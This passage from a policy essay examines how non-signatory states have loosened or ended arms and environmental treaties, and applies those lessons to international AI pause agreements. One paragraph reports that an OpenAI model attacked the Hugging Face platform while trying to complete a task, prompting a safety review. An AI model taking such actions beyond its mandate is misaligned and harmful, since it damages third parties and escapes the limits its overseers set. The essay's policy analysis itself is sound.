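The games are weak evidence about governments because the findings come from structured interviews with the three people who led them, and because one purpose of the games is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The games are more useful for identifying ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often it would. Over the years, the facilitators, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, became more willing to accept that China might win the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. If governments felt the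 same way, a signatory's tolerance of an outsider would depend partly on what it thought the outsider would do with a lead.

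## Treaties that lapsed or loosened because of an outsider

Signatories usually decide privately how much they will tolerate from an outsider, but some treaties write part of that judgement into an escape clause. Such a clause lets a signatory exceed the limits in stated circumstances, such as an outsider's build-up. It may keep a nervous government in a treaty it would otherwise leave, or it may give every signatory a lawful way to resume the race. Governments used two such clauses between 1936 and 1938.

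### The escalator clauses

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in April 1930, had five signatories, but only the United States, Japan and the British Commonwealth accepted Part III, which capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out. Britain expected their rivalry to threaten its position in the Mediterranean, so the three added Article 21, which the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) described as an afterthought.

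A signatory could invoke Article 21 if it judged that its security was "materially affected by new construction of any Power" outside Part III. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and could then go ahead. The other two could make a "proportionate increase" in the same category of ship. The article required no proof and set no maximum or waiting period.

Britain used the article in July 1936, less than six months before the limits expired. It gave notice that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons it was allowed. Outsiders in Europe had begun or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain had only 27 new destroyers coming to replace 117 old ones. The United States then announced, "very reluctantly", that it would keep the same extra tonnage. Japan said it would keep extra destroyers and submarines, although the article let the others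 match Britain only in destroyers, the category Britain had named.

European submarines posed little danger to either country. The New Zealand Herald thought that both were really reacting to each other and to Japan's plans in Asia, and worried that a clause written for the Mediterranean would speed up a race in the Pacific. The right to match was meant to keep a signatory from using an outside threat to gain on the others, but it also let signatories that did not face that threat build more.

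That December, two weeks before the limits expired, Britain decided to use the article again, to keep five old cruisers. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, cited the worsening international situation and did not mention any ship that an outsider was building. The United States did not object (Hansard (1936)).

The next treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of March 1936, was weaker from the start. It limited the size of each ship and its guns, but not how many ships a country could build. Japan and Italy did not sign. Norman Davis told the US Senate that their absence was regrettable but unavoidable (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). The treaty dealt with outsiders in two ways.

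The first was automatic. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan declined five days before the deadline. When a member of Parliament said that the treaty's value was now "practically nil", the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, disagreed (Hansard (1937)).

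Japan's delay in answering hurt Britain more than its refusal did. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had answered, so all five ships of the King George V class got 14-inch guns. The United States was working to a later schedule and could switch to 16-inch guns. A signatory that has to commit itself before an outsider reveals its intentions can end up at a disadvantage even under a clause written to protect it.

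The second was Article 25. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each signatory could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to give notice and reasons, and the signatories would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible. After three months, each was free to act.

### Forty-five thousand tons

Unlike Article 21, Article 25 applied only if an oversized ship existed or somebody had authorised one. Japan made this impossible to establish by refusing in February 1938 to disclose its building plans to the United States. Its stated reason, quoted in *Events Leading Up to World War II*, was that it belonged to "no fair disarmament treaty". Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted in March that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese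 ship. He still wanted to invoke the clause, arguing that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security, and he wanted no new upper limit.

France had no proof either, and was more worried about the treaty. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting at which the French representative asked the British and Americans to consider how the first departure from the limits would affect the countries still keeping to them. The Japanese ambassador had meanwhile asked the British what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British suggested that Japan state that it was not building anything above the limits and did not intend to, and give figures for its maximum tonnages and guns, though they did not expect much to come of this.

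The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and it would displace well over 60,000 tons. British and American officials had guessed 43,000 or more. They would have had to wait years for the proof that the article required.

On 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit, but this was the lowest the three could agree on. It announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the present. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day (Hansard (1938)). According to *Navy Strength*, France had said in April that it would not use the treaty clause allowing larger ships unless another European power went over 35,000 tons. Japan was already building larger ships, but the report also quoted Japanese naval circles as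 saying that larger American ships would compel Japan to do so.

The clause may have preserved the treaty rather than hastened its end. Consultation led the American government, which had wanted no ceiling at all in March, to accept one in June. The signatories loosened the limits only on battleships, although Article 25 would also have let them exceed the limits on aircraft carriers and submarines. The treaty also gave no right to withdraw before it expired at the end of 1942, so without the clause a signatory that felt threatened would have had to break the treaty or persuade the others to amend it.

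But a treaty that lets its signatories build whatever they think they need doesn't restrain them much. A critic in Parliament pointed out in 1937 that if Japan exceeded the limits, the Soviet Union could follow in the Far East just by notifying Britain, and said that calling such a treaty solid and practical was "playing with words" (Hansard). The new limit lasted 14 months, until Britain renounced the naval treaties at the outbreak of war, which is too short a trial to settle the question. Japan, then a signatory, had already done the most damage to naval limitation in 1934, when it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty because the others would not grant it equality.

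The example of A and B suggests when loosening a treaty can save it. Their treaty failed in its third year because each gained 1 from it but lost 1.2 in position. Suppose an escape clause lets both halve their restraint, which halves the benefit to 0.5. If the loss is proportional to the restraint, it falls to 0.6, and the treaty still fails, though by 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the loss is proportional to the square of the restraint, it falls to 0.3, and the treaty is worth 0.2 to each. An escape clause can therefore rescue a treaty when the last part of the restraint does most of the harm to a signatory's position.

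### A rule that switched off

The rules on land warfare agreed at The Hague in 1899 bound the signatories in wars among themselves, but only until a non-signatory joined either side. *Hague Convention IV*, which replaced them in 1907, applied "only if all the belligerents are parties".

The clause applied regardless of how important the outsider was. Serbia, Montenegro and Turkey, among others, had not ratified the 1907 convention when the First World War began, so strictly speaking it bound nobody in that war, not even Britain and Germany in their treatment of each other. The clause had some logic, since an army that observes the rules while its enemy ignores them may be at a disadvantage. But it also freed an army from its duties towards enemies that had accepted the same duties, which that disadvantage could not justify.

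Governments later abandoned the idea. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind their signatories to one another even if another country in the war has not joined. The Nuremberg tribunal found that by 1939 the Hague rules had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed, so it did not need to apply the clause.

### Promises by AI companies

Some AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies. Each policy is one company's promise, not a treaty, and the company can rewrite it. But a company that holds back alone faces the same problem as a signatory.

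OpenAI added an escape clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

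On paper, these conditions are stricter than those of the naval treaties. Hull could not have met the first condition in 1938. But OpenAI doesn't have to consult any other signatory, and it judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's system already helps anyone who asks for help designing a weapon, a second system that does the same may add little risk. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, each careless company adds to the risk, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify another company's.

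OpenAI still called the framework its foundation in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company began revising it in August (Constantin, 2026). One of OpenAI's models had attacked the software platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. OpenAI paused some of its work and postponed its largest planned training run of one kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A company can evidently stop for a while without a promise from its rivals, at least after an accident of its own.

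Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever anyone else did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections. It separates what the company will do whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry that the company cannot commit to following alone. Two promises to delay remain, and both concern models that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

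- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

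Neither promise covers a competitor that is close behind and careless. A and B face such a competitor when C refuses to join. The policy requires no delay in that situation, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The second promise also resembles the Hague clause, since one careless competitor is enough to release the company from it. These conditions make the policy easier to keep. Whether they also make it safer depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise in a real race, and it withdrew that promise before one could test it.

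### The INF Treaty

Most modern arms treaties have no clause like Article 21, so a signatory that wants to respond to an outsider has to leave the treaty altogether. Three recent cases seem to follow that pattern.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. China never signed the treaty and later built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it.

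President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and gave both Russia and China, which was not a party, as reasons. When the United States gave formal notice in February 2019, it based its withdrawal on Russia's breach. It had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Its NATO allies supported the accusation, and Russia denied it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

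A signatory's cheating would therefore have justified leaving even if China had had no missiles. The timing doesn't fit either explanation well, because the United States had stayed in the treaty through two decades of growth in China's force and for about five years after the alleged breach. The most recent change was in the administration. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, had argued in print in 2011 that the treaty should be widened or abandoned, partly because of China.

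Later American actions suggest that China mattered. The day after the treaty ended, the defence secretary said he wanted to place the newly permitted missiles in Asia, and in 2024 the army took a launcher for them to the Philippines. Yet the treaty had never stopped the United States from aiming missiles at China from its many ships and aircraft, so China's missiles made the treaty burdensome but still tolerable.

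The two explanations may be connected. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that Russia's neighbours were free to build missiles that Russia could not have, and that year the two signatories appealed for other countries to join the treaty. If Russia cheated partly because its neighbours were not bound, outsiders helped to end the treaty by prompting the breach. Russia has never admitted the breach, so its motive remains a guess.

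### New START

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Its initial term was ten years from February 2011, and it could be extended once by up to five years. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into the negotiations. China refused because its arsenal was a fraction the size of theirs. President Biden extended the treaty without China in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

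New START's terms allowed no further extension, but the United States and Russia could have kept to its limits informally. Putin offered in September 2025 to do so for a year if the United States did the same. The United States made no such commitment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said as the treaty neared expiry that arms control now had to include China, and Trump said he wanted a better treaty.

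China's buildup had increased the number of warheads the United States might face while keeping to the treaty limit of 1,550. The Pentagon put China's stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. If Russia kept exactly to the limit and China deployed every warhead, the two together would have had about 1,750 in 2020 and 2,150 in 2024, and would have about 2,550 in 2030. If the United States wanted to match both together, its shortfall would grow from 13% of its own force in 2020 to 65% in 2030.

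But a country can deter its rivals without matching their combined total, as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Opponents of a build-up argued that 1,550 warheads would still be plenty for this. They thought the United States should negotiate with China while keeping the limits on Russia.

The treaty had also been failing for reasons unrelated to China. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. It also complained that the treaty left out the British and French arsenals, so both signatories had objections involving outsiders. By 2026 the United States had lost the inspections and regular data exchanges that had been much of what it gained from the treaty. China probably does more to explain why Washington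 did not accept the offer of another year than why the treaty had already lost so much of its value.

### Mines on Russia's border

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China, the United States, India, Pakistan and the two Koreas never did. The signatories have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and for a quarter of a century none of them left.

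In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban together, saying that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland said it also intended to leave. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland and in February for Poland. The governments pointed out that Russia had never accepted the ban and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

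Russia's absence from the convention cannot by itself explain these departures, because Russia had never joined. Finland joined in 2012, much later than most of Europe, after long worrying about its 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, and then destroyed about a million mines. Russia's position on the convention was the same in 2025, but by then it had invaded Ukraine, and the war had shown that minefields could stop an armoured advance. If Russia had signed the convention and invaded anyway, its neighbours would probably have trusted its signature very little.

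All five states that withdrew in under a year had seen the same invasion. States that react to a common threat can leave one after another without influencing each other, so the timing alone doesn't establish that one withdrawal led to the next. The four ministers did act together, though, and each government must have found it easier to leave in company.

The terms of the convention may have hastened the exits. It has no escape clause and allows no reservations, so a state that wanted to mine one border had to leave the whole treaty. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule was meant to prevent states from dropping the ban when it mattered most, but it also means that a state that fears an invasion has to leave before the invasion starts. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave this way, and in 2025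 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for.

An escape clause like Article 25 might have kept the five countries in the treaty. They could have remained barred from selling mines, and from using them except on a threatened border. But countries mainly want to lay mines when they feel threatened, which is when the clause would have exempted them.

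### Treaties that outlived an absence

The landmine convention is also the best example of the opposite outcome, because its membership kept growing for years even though three of the world's strongest military powers stayed out from the beginning. The ban also affected some outsiders. In 2014 the United States adopted most of the convention's terms everywhere except the Korean peninsula. It later reversed that policy, restored it, and then sent mines to Ukraine.

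The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under Biden within months. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. No other country followed the United States out either time, although Argentina considered it. Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed out until then, joined in the months after the first announcement.

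Staying in the agreement requires little, however, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A discouraged government has little reason to leave when it can stay and do less. Only about a dozen of nearly 200 countries submitted new targets by the February 2025 deadline. Many countries had also been late in the previous round, so the American withdrawal may not have contributed to the delay.

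The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, is a better test, and it held up less well. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said the protocol could not work without the United States and China (China had ratified it but had no target). Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets for the period after 2012, and Japan also complained that the largest emitters had none. Cost is a strong rival explanation for Canada's exit. Its emissions were far above its target, and leaving spared it from having to make up the difference, which Kent said would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Still, no outsider was threatening Canada, so resentment of free-riders, or the convenience of blaming them, can be enough to make a country leave when restraint is expensive.

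### What separates the two groups

| Treaty | Did the outsider threaten the states that left or loosened the terms? | What changed beforehand | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1936–1938 | Yes | European submarine building, then Japanese secrecy | Japan's departure from the system and the approach of war |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Yes, in Asia | A new American administration | Russia's breach |
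| New START, 2026 | Yes | China's arsenal roughly tripled | Russia's suspension, and no extension left |
| Landmine convention, five exits | Yes, across a border | Russia invaded Ukraine | The invasion itself |
| Kyoto Protocol, Canada | No | Canada was missing its target | The cost of compliance |
| Landmine convention, 1999–2024 | For most signatories, no | – | Signatories had little need of mines |
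| Paris Agreement | No | The United States left twice | Weak obligations |

The landmine convention allows the cleanest comparison because its text and the outsiders are the same for every signatory. At the start of 2025, eight signatories bordered Russia, which has not joined. Five of them left and Ukraine announced its suspension, while Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, did neither. None of the more than 150 other signatories left with them. A border with Russia therefore predicts who left far better than Russia's absence from the treaty, which was the same for all signatories.

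Bordering Russia does not always lead a state to leave the convention. Norway, like Finland, belongs to NATO and borders Russia in the Arctic, but it had helped to create the convention and chose to stay. Its border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's and lies far from Norway's main cities, so it had less use for mines.

The second condition is that leaving must protect the state against the outsider. A minefield may slow a Russian invasion, and a missile in the Philippines may deter China, but burning more coal would not protect Germany from American emissions. A state can therefore be badly harmed by an outsider and still gain nothing by giving up its restraint, as in the models of shared danger.

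A pause in AI could resemble either group. If C's systems would give it military power that A and B could offset only by building their own, the pause would resemble the missile case. If the main danger is that somebody loses control of a system, another racer is more like another coal plant, adding to a risk that everyone shares. A and B may also disagree about which comparison fits, and the one more worried about C's military power will leave first.

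### The bias in famous failures

These cases are a poor sample. The three modern failures are well known partly because a government blamed an outsider, so they were almost certain to fit the argument. A government that leaves a treaty also has reason to blame an outsider even when other motives matter more. China was a more acceptable reason to give for ending the INF Treaty than a dislike of arms control, and Kent's complaint about absent countries was more acceptable than admitting to a missed target.

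Less famous treaties have lasted for decades despite dangerous outsiders. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and no signatory has left it. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from that treaty, in 2003, and it blamed the United States, a signatory. A count of all partial arms treaties, including every year in which a signatory could have left but did not, would show that signatories rarely leave because of an outsider.

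That count would be biased in the other direction, because states that expect trouble from an outsider often don't sign. The United States stayed out of the landmine convention largely because of North Korea, and Finland waited more than a decade because of Russia. The signatories of the first quarter-century were therefore mostly states that could do without mines, so it is not surprising that they kept their promise. Other treaties were never signed because a necessary country would not take part, so there are no withdrawals from them to count.

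## Ways to hold a partial treaty together

Negotiators who expect an important country to stay out of a treaty can delay the treaty's start until that country joins, penalise the country for refusing, pay it to join, or deny it what it needs to race. An escape clause only limits the damage once the country has stayed out. These remedies address different premises of the argument that an outsider unravels a treaty.

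### Waiting for enough states

A minimum participation rule keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. It targets the second premise, that an outsider does not restrain itself. If a state refuses to join, the treaty may not take effect, leaving that state no restraint by others to benefit from.

In the first example of a public good, A and B got 1 each by going ahead without C, while C got 4. If the treaty instead binds nobody until all three have signed, C gets 3 by signing. Refusing would leave no treaty and give C 0, so it signs. A and B face the same choice.

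But C may refuse anyway. A and B would then get 1 each if they waived the rule and 0 if they kept to it. If C expects them to waive it, C refuses and gets 4. Barrett's warning about renegotiation applies to the threat to keep to the rule, as it does to other punishments. Rivalry can make the threat more believable. If A and B would lose more than 1 a year in position because C was racing, they would prefer no treaty to one without C, and C could not count on a waiver.

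Real treaties set their participation thresholds in very different ways. *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) gives the thresholds for the ozone and climate treaties.

| Treaty | Required before it took effect | Adopted or opened | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states responsible for two thirds of the chemicals in 1986 | 1987 | January 1989 |
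| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states | 1993 | April 1997 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide | 1997 | February 2005 |
| Kyoto Protocol, second period | 144 states | 2012 | 31 December 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of emissions | 2015 | November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force |

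Kyoto's second period ended a few hours after it took legal effect.

Most treaties end up with more members than their minimum-participation rules require, so they would usually still meet the minimum if any one member left. Barrett infers that these rules usually serve to coordinate states rather than to deter free-riders. Coordination is valuable in itself in a trust game, because a state that would show restraint if enough others did can ratify without the risk of being the only one to do so. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) also treats these rules as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

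The states also have to agree on the threshold. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best threshold for a climate treaty changes little with circumstances, and that having many countries can improve the prospects for a treaty. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why a country that plans to free-ride would accept a threshold. In their model, the countries first choose the threshold and then decide whether to sign. This produces a partial treaty just large enough to take effect.

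The ten-state pollution example suggests why a free-rider might agree to a minimum number of signatures. Without a minimum, three states sign and each outsider gets 15.5. If the treaty needs nine signatures, each of the nine gets 41.5 by signing and only 9.5 if the treaty fails, so they sign, and the tenth state gets 81.5. A state that intends to stay out therefore gains from a high minimum, as long as the others can meet it, but the difficulty is that every state would prefer to be the one that stays out.

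*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports an experiment in which players voted on the minimum participation threshold. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, they often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have made them better off, much as volunteers in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues refused to leave anyone out.

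### When one state can block the treaty

A state whose ratification is needed for a treaty to take effect can also demand something in return. Kyoto had to be ratified by states that together produced at least 55% of the emissions counted towards its threshold. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so after the United States pulled out in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November.

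The test-ban treaty shows what happens when holdouts want more than the other states will give, or when the other states have nothing to offer that would persuade them. It can't take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either never ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. India proposed that it instead take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, as the chemical weapons treaty did. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would never have taken effect either if it had named the states it needed. Koplow (2017) proposed a supplementary agreement that would let willing states bring the test ban into force among themselves, as states did for the Law of the Sea Convention in 1994. Such an agreement is useful, but future holdouts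 also learn from it that the others may eventually go ahead without them.

A minimum participation rule usually gives no protection once a treaty has taken effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. Negotiators who fear a chain of withdrawals could add a clause that ends the treaty if membership falls below that number. Each remaining member would then know that leaving would end the treaty, but a single hostile government could also end it for everyone by leaving.

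### Making it costly to stay out

Trade penalties also give outsiders, who are otherwise assumed not to restrain themselves, a reason to do so. They can reduce leakage as well, because producers that move to a non-signatory country lose their customers in the signatory countries.

A penalty becomes stronger as a treaty grows. Suppose ten equal states trade with one another, and each trading partner is worth 1 a year to a state. Joining a treaty costs a state 4 a year, after counting the benefit it gets from its own restraint. Members ban trade with outsiders. A state that sees six others inside gets 6 − 4 = 2 from joining and 3 from staying out, because it can still trade with the three other outsiders. If seven others are inside, it gets 3 from joining and 2 from staying out. A treaty of eight therefore grows until everyone has joined, while a treaty of six falls apart. (The benefit of other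 states' restraint doesn't affect the choice, because a state receives it either way.)

Trade penalties work best alongside a minimum participation rule, because no state wants to be among the first few members of a treaty that imposes them. In a 1997 model of trade sanctions, Barrett found that states would choose to include such a rule. He also found that a credible threat to stop trading can sustain cooperation in cases where a threat to stop cutting pollution cannot.

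The main evidence on trade penalties comes from the Montreal Protocol. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how they worked. Signatories stopped importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-signatories in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They then banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers. From 1993 a signatory also had to count its exports to non-signatories as its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. A non-signatory was exempt if it could prove it was meeting the treaty's limits, so a country could avoid the penalties without signing.

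South Korea was the most important country to respond. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mainly to markets that the treaty could have closed. The signatories were considering a ban on goods made with the chemicals, even goods that contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later the signatories dropped the proposed ban because detecting traces of the chemicals would have cost more than it was worth. The threat of a ban may therefore have persuaded South Korea to join even though the signatories could not have enforced it.

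The OECD thinks the effect of the penalties can't be separated from that of other inducements, which included money, new technology and a ten-year grace period for developing countries. The ozone treaty was also a relatively easy case. Barrett calculates that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The penalties were needed mainly to bring in poorer countries and stop factories from moving. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty for staying out.

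### Tariffs instead of bans

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to discourage free-riding. Its members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with tariffs of up to 10%. With no tariff, no lasting club did much more than its members would have done alone. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent attracted nearly every region. At $100 a ton, participation was far from complete even with a 10% tariff.

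The threat of a small tariff is more credible than the threat of a ban, because foreign sellers absorb part of the tariff and the country that imposes it can gain overall. But Nordhaus assumed that a change in trade law would keep outsiders from retaliating. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can enlarge coalitions that are already large, but that retaliation can destabilise small ones. The effect on world welfare is mixed, because tariffs also distort trade.

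No government has tried Nordhaus's uniform tariff. The European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied to imports since January 2026, covers steel, cement and a few other goods. Importers pay for the carbon emitted in making these goods, less any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge therefore does more to limit leakage than to punish a country for refusing a treaty.

A penalty has to hurt the outsider more than restraint would, but hurt the signatories little enough that they would still impose it. In the example with ten states, if eight signatories ban trade with the two outsiders, each outsider loses 8 and each signatory loses only 2. If one outsider were a great power whose trade was worth 6 to each signatory, each signatory would lose 7. The signatories would be tempted to let the great power free-ride, and smaller states might then ask why the ban applied to them.

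Rivalry raises the penalty needed to make states cooperate. A state that expects AI to bring it military dominance won't give that up to avoid a 5% tariff on its exports. Trade penalties may work better on states that want to sell AI than on those that want it for military advantage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation to certify that states enforce safety standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, few other countries would want to lose access to their markets.

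### Paying states to join

Payments address the first premise, that restraint is costly to the state that practises it. The OECD reports that very few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol until 1990, despite the trade penalties and the grace period. India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's population, made clear they would join only if they received enough money. The signatories then created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of meeting their obligations. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million for India and China, and grew to $540 million for 1997–99. Membership rose quickly, and 163 countries had ratified the protocol by 1997.

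The grace period let India and China increase their consumption of the main chemicals before they had to cut back. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. In a race, a grace period that long could give the outsider time to get everything it wanted before the limits applied.

Payments can also reward states for refusing. In the three-state example, A and B get 1 each without C and would get 3 each with it. C gets 4 outside and 3 inside, so A and B could each pay it 0.5 to join and still have 2.5. C would then get 4, more than either state that joined willingly. B may notice this and refuse too, and if all three states wait for an offer, they all get 0.

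The ozone fund limited this problem by using a fixed test to decide which countries to pay. Only developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year qualified, so a rich country could not qualify by threatening to leave. The fund also paid only the agreed extra costs, which left less to gain by holding out for more. Still, India and China had successfully bargained for the fund's creation.

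Treaties can offer members benefits other than money. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with civilian nuclear power and how the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry. Brumme and Rübbelke suggest that countries that cut emissions could form a club to develop clean technology and keep some of the gains to themselves. Benefits that only members receive give states a reason to join that the treaty's shared benefit does not, because free-riders get the shared benefit anyway.

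Some statistical evidence favors rewards over threats. In *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, Bernauer used data on more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 and found no significant effect of monitoring and enforcement provisions on how many states ratified a treaty. There was more support for the idea that assistance attracts members. But environmental treaties rarely require a state to fall behind a military rival, and treaty makers may offer assistance mainly when they expect many countries to accept it.

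With AI, the reward for joining a treaty may itself be dangerous. Computing power provided for medical research could also be used to train a more capable general system, so the signatories would have to supervise its use. Supervised access might attract a poor country with no AI industry, but a country a year behind the leaders needs it less and has more to gain from racing.

### Slowing the outsider down

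If the signatories can't bring an outsider into the treaty, they may be able to slow it down by denying it inputs. This addresses the third and fourth premises, that the outsider's advance harms the signatories' relative position and that this harm grows the longer the signatories hold back.

In the example based on Gan's model, a follower six steps behind needed about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Halving either the speed of the follower's own research or the rate at which it learns from the leader's work would extend this to about 16.5 months, and halving both would double it to 24 months. Limits on chips would mainly slow the follower's own research, while better security at the leader's laboratories would mainly slow how fast the follower learns from the leader's work.

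The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has designed a treaty around this remedy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The main limit is on the number of computing operations used to train a system.

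- Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- The coalition would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

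Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that did nothing about the rest of the world would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team later replied on LessWrong to the objection that outsiders would destroy such an agreement, and accepted much of it. The coalition would have to pay to monitor outsiders, who could attract researchers or host secret projects for signatories. Companies in signatory countries might also lobby their governments to leave so they could compete with less careful companies abroad. If the signatories thought they couldn't stop an outsider's project, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

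The team's answer combines several remedies. Members would get access to supervised computing power, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services and lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Citizens of member states could not fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters. If any state, member or not, still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

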